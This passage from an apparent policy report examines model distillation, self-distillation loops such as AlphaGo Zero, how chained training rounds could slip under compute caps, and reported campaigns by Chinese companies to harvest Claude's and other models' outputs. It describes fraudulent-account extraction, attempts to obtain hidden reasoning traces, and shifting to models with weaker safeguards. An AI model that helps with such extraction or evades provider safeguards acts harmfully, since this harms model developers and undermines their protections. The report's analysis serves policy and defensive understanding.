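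Most proposed remedies keep the student close to situations the teacher can handle. TCOD begins with short stretches of each task and gradually lengthens them. The curriculum method lets the teacher take some turns early in training, then hands them over to the student. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) chooses which turns the teacher should supervise and how much to trust its guidance on each. *State-OPD* (2026) has the student try several complete responses where it is most uncertain.

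Lyu and colleagues avoided much of the problem by having the teacher correct only the student's first mistake. The steps before it are correct, so the teacher continues from a situation familiar to it. They argue that this makes errors grow linearly, instead of quadratically, with the number of steps, provided the student's error rate stays low in the situations it reaches itself. They treated tasks still unsolved after five corrections as too hard to teach by this method.

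State-OPD, like Choi and colleagues' method, was tested on simulated household tasks, school science experiments and online shopping. These tasks are much simpler than repairing real software, so success on them is only modest evidence that on-policy distillation will work for tasks with hundreds of steps.

A teacher with higher test scores does not always help, either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation succeeds only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover.

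### Merging specialists into one model

Several large models released in 2026 instead use on-policy distillation to combine separate specialists into one model. Their developers first train the specialists, for example in programming or tool use. The student then attempts a task, and the specialist for that kind of task scores the attempt.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model made from seven specialists in this way. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one made from twelve and cites earlier recipes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks with another trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

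In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a student taught by six specialists recovered 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. But the specialists were the same size as the student and started from the same model, so the result does not show how much skill passes from a large model to a small one.

On-policy training may not be essential for this job. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites research in which well-tuned off-policy distillation did just as well, and simply merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the merged parameters directly, layer by layer, from text the specialists wrote. Using text the student wrote instead brought no improvement.

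### The need for a running teacher

Off-policy distillation requires only stored text from the teacher, so anyone with a copy of its trajectories can train on them, even if the teacher no longer exists. On-policy distillation requires the teacher to be running throughout training, because each round produces new student text for it to evaluate.

| What the developer needs | What the teacher provides | Examples |
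|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Trajectories written in advance | SWE-smith, DeepSeek's students |
| A running teacher that returns text | Corrections, or its own response to the student's situation | Lyu and colleagues, Choi and colleagues |
| A running teacher that returns probabilities for the student's tokens | One number per token | Thinking Machines Lab, *Motif 3* |
| A running teacher that returns its full set of probabilities | A number for every word or word piece in the vocabulary, at each position | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, *Beam Model Technical Report* |

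Companies that sell access to closed models often return only text, which rules out the methods in the last two rows. An outsider could still pay to have such a model correct a student's mistakes. With an open-weight teacher, a developer can use any of these methods privately.

Running the teacher adds little to training time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replacing one 4B teacher with three models totalling 16B parameters made each training step only 20% slower, because generating the student's text took most of the time. But a large teacher has to fit in memory, and a developer with many specialist teachers has to keep swapping them in and out.

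Researchers already count this compute when they compare methods. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) includes the compute used to generate the student's text, score it with both models and train the student. A compute rule could do the same, but it would have to cover scoring explicitly, because a teacher that only returns probabilities generates no training text. Counting scoring would add only a tiny amount to the total, as with generation compute.

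Control over access could matter more. A law that shut down above-cap teachers, or allowed only licensed companies to run them, would stop on-policy distillation from those models wherever it could be enforced. A company hosting a teacher could also record who sent text for the teacher to score. Neither measure would stop people from training on trajectories they had already saved.

Alibaba's comparison gives a rough idea of what developers would lose without a running teacher. Its 8B student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after training on stored text alone. Adding RL, which needs no teacher, raised the score to 67.6%, while adding a running teacher instead raised it to 74.4%. Without the teacher, the student would have scored about seven points lower and needed ten times as many GPU-hours, but it would have kept most of its skill.

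## AlphaGo Zero and repeated self-distillation

A developer without access to a stronger model can sometimes use the student as its own teacher, which is called self-distillation. Many models give better answers when they spend more computation on each one. The developer can collect these better answers, train the model to produce them with less computation, and repeat the process with the improved model. The best-known success of self-distillation is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

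### Learning from search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes AlphaGo Zero, which combines one neural network with a search program. For any board position, the network gives a probability p to each move and a forecast v of the winner. The search then runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows promising moves and likely replies until it reaches a new position, where it runs the network again. The search favours moves that have led to good positions, with a bonus for moves with a high p that it has rarely tried. It visits strong moves far more often than weak ones, so each move's share of the visits, π, is usually a better guide to play than p.

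The program plays both sides of a game this way. The rules of Go then settle the winner, z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the last term, weighted by the constant c, discourages overfitting. The middle term is distillation as Hinton and colleagues defined it, except that the search supplies the teacher's probabilities. The improved network then guides the next searches, which makes them stronger.

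AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted the moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. A teacher that improves along with the student does not limit the student the way a fixed set of expert games can.

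DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. With search, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the same network reached 3,055. This was more than 2,000 points below its teacher, the network with search, but close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that searched using 176 graphics chips. The network had therefore learned a great deal of what search can find.

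### The cost of a move

Generating data accounts for nearly all of the compute in AlphaGo Zero, whereas it added only about 0.3% in the earlier example of a teacher writing trajectories for an 8B student. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate a move, while training on that move took 10¹¹ FLOP, about 540 times less.

The ratio follows from the method. Each of the 1,600 simulations runs the network once, which takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The training and generation rules imply that training on a position takes about three times as much compute as that. The table applies these estimates to the 40-day run, assuming games averaged 200 moves.

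| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating moves by search | (29 million games) × 200 × (5.4 × 10¹³) | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Training the network | (3.1 million batches) × (2,048 positions) × 10¹¹ | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |

A rule that counted only the training passes would capture about 0.2% of AlphaGo Zero's total compute. Erben and colleagues would also count the compute spent generating the self-play games. Their test includes any computation that updates the model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The games meet the second condition because they would be much less useful for training a different network. The test would exclude standard datasets that any developer could reuse.

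Text written by a language model is harder to classify. In their analysis of Tülu 405B, Erben and colleagues count the responses used in one training stage as reusable data, even those from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. A test that detects self-play might therefore miss a loop that runs on saved text.

### Expert iteration and its descendants

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. Their "expert" is a slow search and their "apprentice" is a fast network. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. After training, the apprentice played without any search and won 87 of 162 games against an opponent that ran 10,000 search simulations per move.

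The apprentice then made the search much better. A search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the plain search, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Anthony and colleagues point out that the apprentice can gain at most the expert's lead over it in each round. Its actual gain depends on how closely it learns to match the expert. If extra search no longer improves on the network's first guess, further rounds won't improve the network.

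The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, credits Paul Christiano with a third independent discovery of the method, made in 2017 in the context of AI safety. In Christiano's version, called iterated amplification, a developer amplifies a model by letting it call itself many times on a problem, distils the result into a new model that answers without those calls, and then amplifies the new model. Ord suggests that a language model's long reasoning could take the place of AlphaGo Zero's search, with each successor learning to reach the final answer without writing out the hidden steps.

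Language-model developers often use a simpler amplifier. They sample many attempts and keep those that pass a check. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so the model together with the check is a much stronger teacher than the model alone. STaR (2022) and ReST (2023) were early methods that trained models on their own filtered outputs.

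Methods from 2026 use weaker checks or none. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has Qwen3 models judge their own answers and reports gains in mathematics, science and coding. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model also writes the problems, and the teacher is a running average of the student's past parameters. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) samples solutions under particular randomness settings and trains on all of them without checking whether they are correct. This improved programming scores for six models from three families.

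### Gains from round to round

*rStar-Math* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B in four rounds, using 747,000 problems with known answers. In each round, a search built solutions step by step, and each step had to include Python code that ran. The researchers trained the model on the two best-rated correct solutions to each problem. They also trained a second model to rate steps, whose ratings guided the later searches. The first round was ordinary distillation, because its data came from a DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters, but the 7B model itself generated the data for the later rounds.

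In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a 14B model write complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions. The model first trained on 111 reference games. In each later round, it made eight attempts per description, and the researchers added the games that launched without errors to its training data. They tested it on types of game absent from the training set. They also ran the experiment with an 8B model.

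The table gives the share of mathematics problems solved, or of attempted games that launched cleanly, in percent.

| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rStar-Math*, MATH | 58.8 | 69.6 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| *rStar-Math*, AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 14B | 8.8 | 13.6 | 30.9 | 42.2 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, 8B | 3.5 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 17.0 | – |

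By the third round, the 7B mathematics model had surpassed the 236B model that generated its first training data. The larger model scored 75.3% on MATH and 13.3% on AIME. The researchers stopped after round four because they were running out of usable problems. The loop had solved 90% of the problems, and 19 of the 20 unsolved ones that the researchers checked by hand had incorrect reference answers. Some of the last round's gain came from heavier search, since the researchers allowed up to 128 more attempts on problems still unsolved after the first 16.

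Zhou and colleagues' models were still improving when the experiment ended. A game that launches can still be bad, but the games also improved according to a judge that played no part in training. The share of attempts that both launched and matched the description rose from 5.0% to 14.4%.

Gains from repeated distillation end sooner when the teacher is fixed. Cao and colleagues repeated their method, which trains a small agent to prefer a stronger model's runs to its own, four times on a 3B model. Its MATH score went from 55.5% to 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and then 61.0%. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a 4B student learned programming from a 30B teacher, and two more rounds after the first added only 0.44 points. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares a fixed teacher with an updated one in the same experiment. The teacher is a copy of the student that is given the student's first attempt and whether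 it was right. Progress levelled off while the copy stayed the same, and resumed when the researchers replaced it with the improved student.

### Where the loop breaks down

If a self-distillation loop accepts wrong answers, it trains the model on them. Zhou and colleagues repeated their first round with a lenient check, which accepted 887 of 888 games although only 73 launched cleanly. They trained the model on the same number of examples as in the original round, but 81% of them were broken. Afterwards, 8.6% of the model's games launched, no better than before the round.

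They then measured the effect on programming problems by mixing correct and incorrect solutions in known proportions. Training on only correct solutions raised the score by 7.4 points. The gain was 3.6 points when half the solutions were correct and 1.9 when a quarter were, so it was nearly proportional to the share of correct solutions. Wrongly rejecting correct solutions had almost no effect as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Withholding three quarters of them changed the score by 0.03 points. Making four times as many attempts added 1.6 points when a solution had to pass every test, but gave no clear gain when it had to pass only some.

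The need to check answers favours mathematics and programming, where a program can do it, over long tasks whose success is hard to judge. A model can grade its own answers instead, but this is riskier. *Self-Verified Distillation* warns that training on self-checked answers can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

Repeated self-training also tends to narrow the range of solutions a model produces. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B coding model on everything it wrote, for five rounds. The share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, but the share solved within 64 attempts fell from 72.0% to 70.4%, and the number of structurally different correct programs fell by a third. This narrowing matters for the next round because search depends on the model trying different things.

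*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Training a model on its own samples moves its parameters in no particular direction on average, but the randomness of sampling can still reduce variety. As a simplified case, suppose a model knows several ways to solve a problem, and each round resets their probabilities to their proportions in n samples. A method that gets no samples disappears permanently. The chance that two random solutions use different methods is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each round. With 16 samples, the number Long and colleagues drew per problem, that chance would average about 72% of its starting value after five rounds.

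The loss is partly avoidable. When Long and colleagues slightly altered the model's internal activity while it generated training data, the model kept 90% of its variety and solved 72.6% of problems within 64 attempts each. With one attempt, it scored about a point lower than with plain self-training.

Even with an exact check, a loop may only make existing skill more reliable. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports that after three rounds on text-manipulation puzzles, the trained model beat its starting model with a normal number of attempts but fell behind it when both had many. Zhou and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since the share of test tasks their 14B model solved within 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%. But their starting model could probably have solved the remaining tasks with many more attempts, so this too may be a gain in efficiency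 more than a new ability.

Model size sets another limit. One round raised the score of Zhou and colleagues' 14B model by 4.9 points and that of their 8B model by 2.7. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites research that found that models below a critical size cannot learn rare, complex tasks even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up their capacity. Better data from earlier rounds would not remove that limit, and a larger student takes more compute to train. At 10 trillion training tokens, a 10²⁴ FLOP cap allows about 17 billion active parameters, regardless of the number of earlier rounds.

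### The ratchet argument

If each model can train a slightly better successor, a developer could chain many training runs, each under the cap, to produce a model that no single capped run could have produced. This ratchet argument is the most serious challenge that self-distillation poses to a compute cap.

Ord raises two worries about training-compute rules. The simpler one is that, without further training, a developer could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by giving it 10,000 times as much computation for each answer. Ruiloba Portilla tested this against public benchmark results. On a science test, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as many tokens to reach the same score. At that rate, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute would need about 16,000 times as many tokens, which is close to Ord's figure. But scores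 stopped rising well before that point, and models trained with more compute did better at every token budget.

The ratchet might avoid this plateau, because each round needs only a modest improvement over the current model and the next round starts from a better one. Ord considers it a plausible route to very rapid progress but says it is "not at all clear whether this would work" for language models. The process could level off quickly, need ever larger models, or take too long at each step. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the need for ever larger models "remains a challenge". The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes training data cheaper to generate, but it is not possible to tell from public data whether AI companies are running such loops.

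AlphaGo Zero shows that repeated self-distillation can work. Its 40-day run took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but the method doesn't require an unbroken run. DeepMind could have divided it into ten stages of 3 × 10²² FLOP and called the network from each stage a new model. A cap of 10²³ FLOP per model would have stopped a single run a third of the way through, but it would have allowed all ten stages if regulators counted each one separately. However, Go provides a perfect check on who won, unlimited practice, and a search that reliably improves on the network's own play.

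There is much less evidence for language models. The experiments here ran for at most five rounds on models of 14B parameters or fewer, and none compared the final model with the best possible result from a single run of the same size. They support the claim that repeated self-distillation can keep improving a model for a few rounds in fields where answers can be checked exactly. It is unknown whether dozens of large rounds would keep adding general or agentic skill, and a regulator could not safely rule it out.

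### Ten rounds under one cap

Suppose a developer runs ten rounds of 2 × 10²³ FLOP each under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. Each round is enough compute to pre-train a 3.3-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The developer can either keep training the same model or start each round with a fresh student, which is trained on the previous model's outputs but inherits none of its weights. The table shows the tenth model's total under three counting rules, excluding generation compute.

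| What the rule counts | Same model trained throughout | Fresh student each round |
|---|---|---|
| The latest round only | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ |
| All training behind the inherited weights | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |
| All training behind the inherited weights and outputs | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Under the second rule, a developer who keeps training the same model reaches the cap after five rounds, but a developer who trains a new student each round never reaches it, because the count restarts each time. After ten rounds, both have used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap, and both have a model that benefits from the nine earlier rounds.

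Developers already train fresh student models for ordinary technical reasons. Anthony and colleagues' basic method retrains the apprentice from scratch in every round. Zhou and colleagues returned to the same base model each round and trained a new adapter, a small set of added parameters, on a growing collection of games. Only the data carried gains from one round to the next. *rStar-Math* goes a step further, using solutions from the 7B model's fourth round to train three other small models.

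If each round starts again from the same base model, a rule that counts the compute used to produce a model's weights leaves out the earlier rounds. Suppose the base took 5 × 10²³ FLOP and each round adds 2 × 10²³. Every round's model would then count as 7 × 10²³ FLOP, however many rounds came before it. If the developer instead carried the weights forward from round to round, the tenth model would count as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

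Counting generation compute would not close this gap. Suppose the previous model generates a tenth of a fresh student's 10 trillion training tokens, and the developer keeps one attempt in 16. Generating all the attempts takes 2 × (3.3 billion parameters) × (16 trillion tokens), or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about half the compute used to train the student. The student's total is still only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, because the rule counts the latest round of generation but not the earlier rounds that improved its teacher.

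MIRI's draft treaty adds a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training runs, according to Ruiloba Portilla's summary. A single 2 × 10²³ FLOP round of further training on an existing model would exceed that limit, but using the same compute to pre-train a new student would not. The draft would also require developers to declare runs above 10²² FLOP and get them approved, so inspectors could at least see a long series of large rounds.

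A rule that adds up compute across rounds would not catch loops as small as the published ones. Long and colleagues' five rounds used about 6.4 million training tokens in all, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a 1.5B model, which would make no practical difference to that model's total. Such a rule would matter only for developers who repeat pre-training or generate data on a very large scale.

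## The campaigns to distill Claude and other American models

US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese AI companies can buy, which puts them in roughly the position of a developer under a compute cap. American developers face no such limit, and Chinese companies have found ways to use their models, which is quicker than teaching their own models themselves. According to the American developers and the US government, several Chinese companies have collected outputs from American models since late 2024 and trained their own models on them.

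These campaigns are the largest real test of distillation by developers short of compute, but they make a poor experiment. Although the accusers can count what the companies took, no one has published how the resulting models would have performed without it.

### From three companies to seven

The first accusation came in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, when the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models, Just Security reports.

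Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave the first detailed figures. Three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, each consisting of a request and Claude's response. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting responses. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

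In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of models built this way may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the American think tank SCSP.

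On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

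Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out two days later and covers seven companies. The table shows the five for which Anthropic gives counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Reasoning traces for agentic tasks, software engineering and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Reasoning traces, and answers to its own customers |
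| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, and answers to its own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning up traces it had already collected |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | Turning its users' sessions into training data |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of Claude's exchanges from data vendors, and MiniMax, which ran a service reselling access to American models.

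The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, but they cover different periods and include more than training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, without telling the customers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. SCSP also stresses that counts like these are allegations by the provider.

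### Agentic skill and the reasoning behind it

Anthropic says all three early campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, while Moonshot also sought data for agents that operate a computer. The agencies say Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax targeted software engineering, and StepFun targeted coding and agentic functions. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, explains the appeal in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In February, he thought Claude Opus 4.6 handled agentic tasks better than any other model, which made it an obvious model to distill. He expected that advantage to fade within months, as it had in mathematics.

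Some companies also used Claude to support their student models' RL. Early on, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude a source of rewards. Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and score training data, and Alibaba used it to help build training environments. A rule that defined distillation only as training on a teacher's text would not cover using the teacher to grade the student's work or design its training tasks.

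The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows to customers only as a summary. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that when Anthropic compared the two, a student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI also found that exact traces taught coding and defensive security better than summaries did.

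Hiding the reasoning therefore weakens distillation but does not stop it. The student trained on summaries still scored well above the 58.2% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher in SWE-smith, scored on the same test. Comparing training on summaries with training on full traces shows how much the full traces added, but the report doesn't give the student's score before training, so its overall gain from Claude is unknown.

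### What the new defences achieved

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that Anthropic was counting extracted reasoning tokens. The figure therefore leaves out Claude's answers and actions, which users still receive and which can also train a student model. It also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic fails to detect.

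The defences restrict access to saved reasoning, block attempts to extract it, and impose tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. 许 reports that Anthropic also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A company that sells access to its models thus has a financial reason to tolerate distillers, even when it objects to them.

OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. In its own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers, because it is often where they first see that an agent is going wrong.

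One company's defences can also push distillers towards another's models. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards got in the way. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's leading model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose those two because they considered the safeguards weaker.

### More data than published experiments needed

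Anthropic reports the number of exchanges rather than tokens, so comparing the campaigns with published experiments requires guessing how long an exchange is. In February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax, which gave a combined total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. The agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. The last row of the table uses 1,000 as the low estimate and 25,000 as the high one. The figures for Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 come from RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, and the figure for Olmo 3 comes from Lambert, who worked on it.

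| Training set or campaign | Examples or exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 4.7 million |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | At most 164 million |
| Tülu 3 | About 1 million | About 500 million |
| DeepSeek's set for the R1 students | 804,745 | 4.3 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 1.2 million | About 10 billion |
| Olmo 3, fine-tuning set | – | 20 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16.4 million | 150 to 400 billion |
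| Five companies, September report | 190 million | 0.2 to 4.8 trillion |

Even the low estimate for the five companies is more than 40 times the size of the dataset that trained R1's students. For agents, comparing completed runs may be more useful. SWE-smith's successful runs averaged 29 actions, each requiring one call to the model. At 30 exchanges per run, 190 million exchanges would be about 6.3 million attempted tasks, 350 times as many as Claude attempted for SWE-smith. DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks in July would be about 400,000 attempted tasks.

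The amount of data clearly did not limit these companies. They may have discarded most of it, and companies with several models could divide it among those models. Volume is also a poor measure of benefit, since s1 gained almost as much from 1,000 selected examples as from 59,000. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in agentic skill, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

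Generation compute is negligible for a carefully chosen dataset, but it could affect a compute total when a developer collects everything it can. In the earlier example, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to write 10 billion tokens. The same hypothetical teacher would have used between 3 × 10²² FLOP, at 1,000 tokens per exchange, and 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, at 25,000, to handle Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. The higher figure is three quarters of the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

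### How much the copying contributed

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Such campaigns show that the companies wanted the data badly, but not that their models depend on it. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost.

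Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Those models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1, so DeepSeek could only have used them to train later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3.

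The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, although DeepSeek had earlier denied that R1 depended on rivals' outputs. In response to the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models too. This defends distillation in general but leaves open how much Chinese models gained from American ones.

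Researchers who doubt the agencies' conclusion mostly credit the companies' own engineering and training. Lambert thinks the volumes reported in February could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but doesn't consider them crucial. Developers use distilled text mainly at the start, to give a model basic reasoning habits or to move into a new field. They then have to generate and filter more data and run extensive RL, in which the student produces its own attempts. Those attempts use most of RL's compute, and a teacher's saved text can't replace them. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a student sometimes gets worse after training on a strong model's outputs.

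*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that training on frontier models' outputs is an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to those models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of data from their own products.

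There are also reasons to think these researchers underestimate the effect. Lambert called DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible when Anthropic had reported only 150,000 exchanges. In July, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cited the same number as a sign that a strong Chinese model may not need much distillation. Anthropic has since counted 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. The new count doesn't show that DeepSeek's earlier models depended on Claude, but the company is no longer an example of a developer that barely distils.

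Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with more compute have produced many of the most notable innovations, and that those with less are unlikely to innovate faster. If so, copying matters more to companies with less compute. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says that distillation helps make China "an even faster follower", a more modest claim than the agencies'.

Benchmark trends can't settle the dispute. SCSP used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the best American and Chinese models, and found that the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns have run since at least late 2024, so the gap grew while they were under way, but it might have grown more without them. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the harvested data,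 but none of the companies has published one.

Alibaba's small 8B student got a substantial start from training on stored text, and RL then added a lot more. The Chinese companies' large models probably gained in a similar way, with the most help in newer fields such as agentic coding, but the companies still needed enough chips for their own pre-training and RL. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also says that a student's abilities depend partly on the compute available to train it. A compute cap would therefore still restrain a developer that copied freely, but the developer could reach more skill under the cap than it could without a teacher.

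### American bills

Two bills in Congress respond to the campaigns. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would authorize the government to impose sanctions. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance for preventing such attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, says distillation lets competitors stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies for "5 to 10% of the spend", a figure he does not derive from any published accounts.

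Sokhansanj argues that the law should target fraudulent access and not treat a model's outputs as its owner's property, because such property rights could stop legitimate developers from building open models. He also wants the government to study how much distillation adds before it imposes tougher rules. Part of his legal argument is now weaker, because in July he saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, but in September Anthropic reported that several companies had extracted it. Lambert doubts that any law could fully stop distillation and thinks that restricting chip sales would have a much greater effect.

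### Finding the teacher

Both bills concern access to American models, and neither would change how regulators count training compute. If a cap counted a teacher model's compute toward its students' totals, regulators would have to know which models each student was distilled from, and the campaigns show how hard that could be.

The company that owns a teacher model may not know which students are trained on its outputs. SenseTime got its transcripts from vendors, who had obtained them from services that ordinary people used to reach Claude. Anthropic's records would show those people's requests, but not that SenseTime later trained on the answers. Saved transcripts can also be passed on long after the exchanges took place, and developers could still train students on them if a cap shut Claude down.

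The developer of a student model may deny that the model had a teacher, or may not know. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add the OpenAI answers that it found among the web pages in its training data. A company that buys a mixed set of transcripts may not be able to tell which model produced each one. According to Lambert, students trained on Claude's reasoning sometimes identify themselves as Claude. This can give a regulator a clue that the developer used Claude's outputs, but the regulator can't tell from it how much of that data the developer used.

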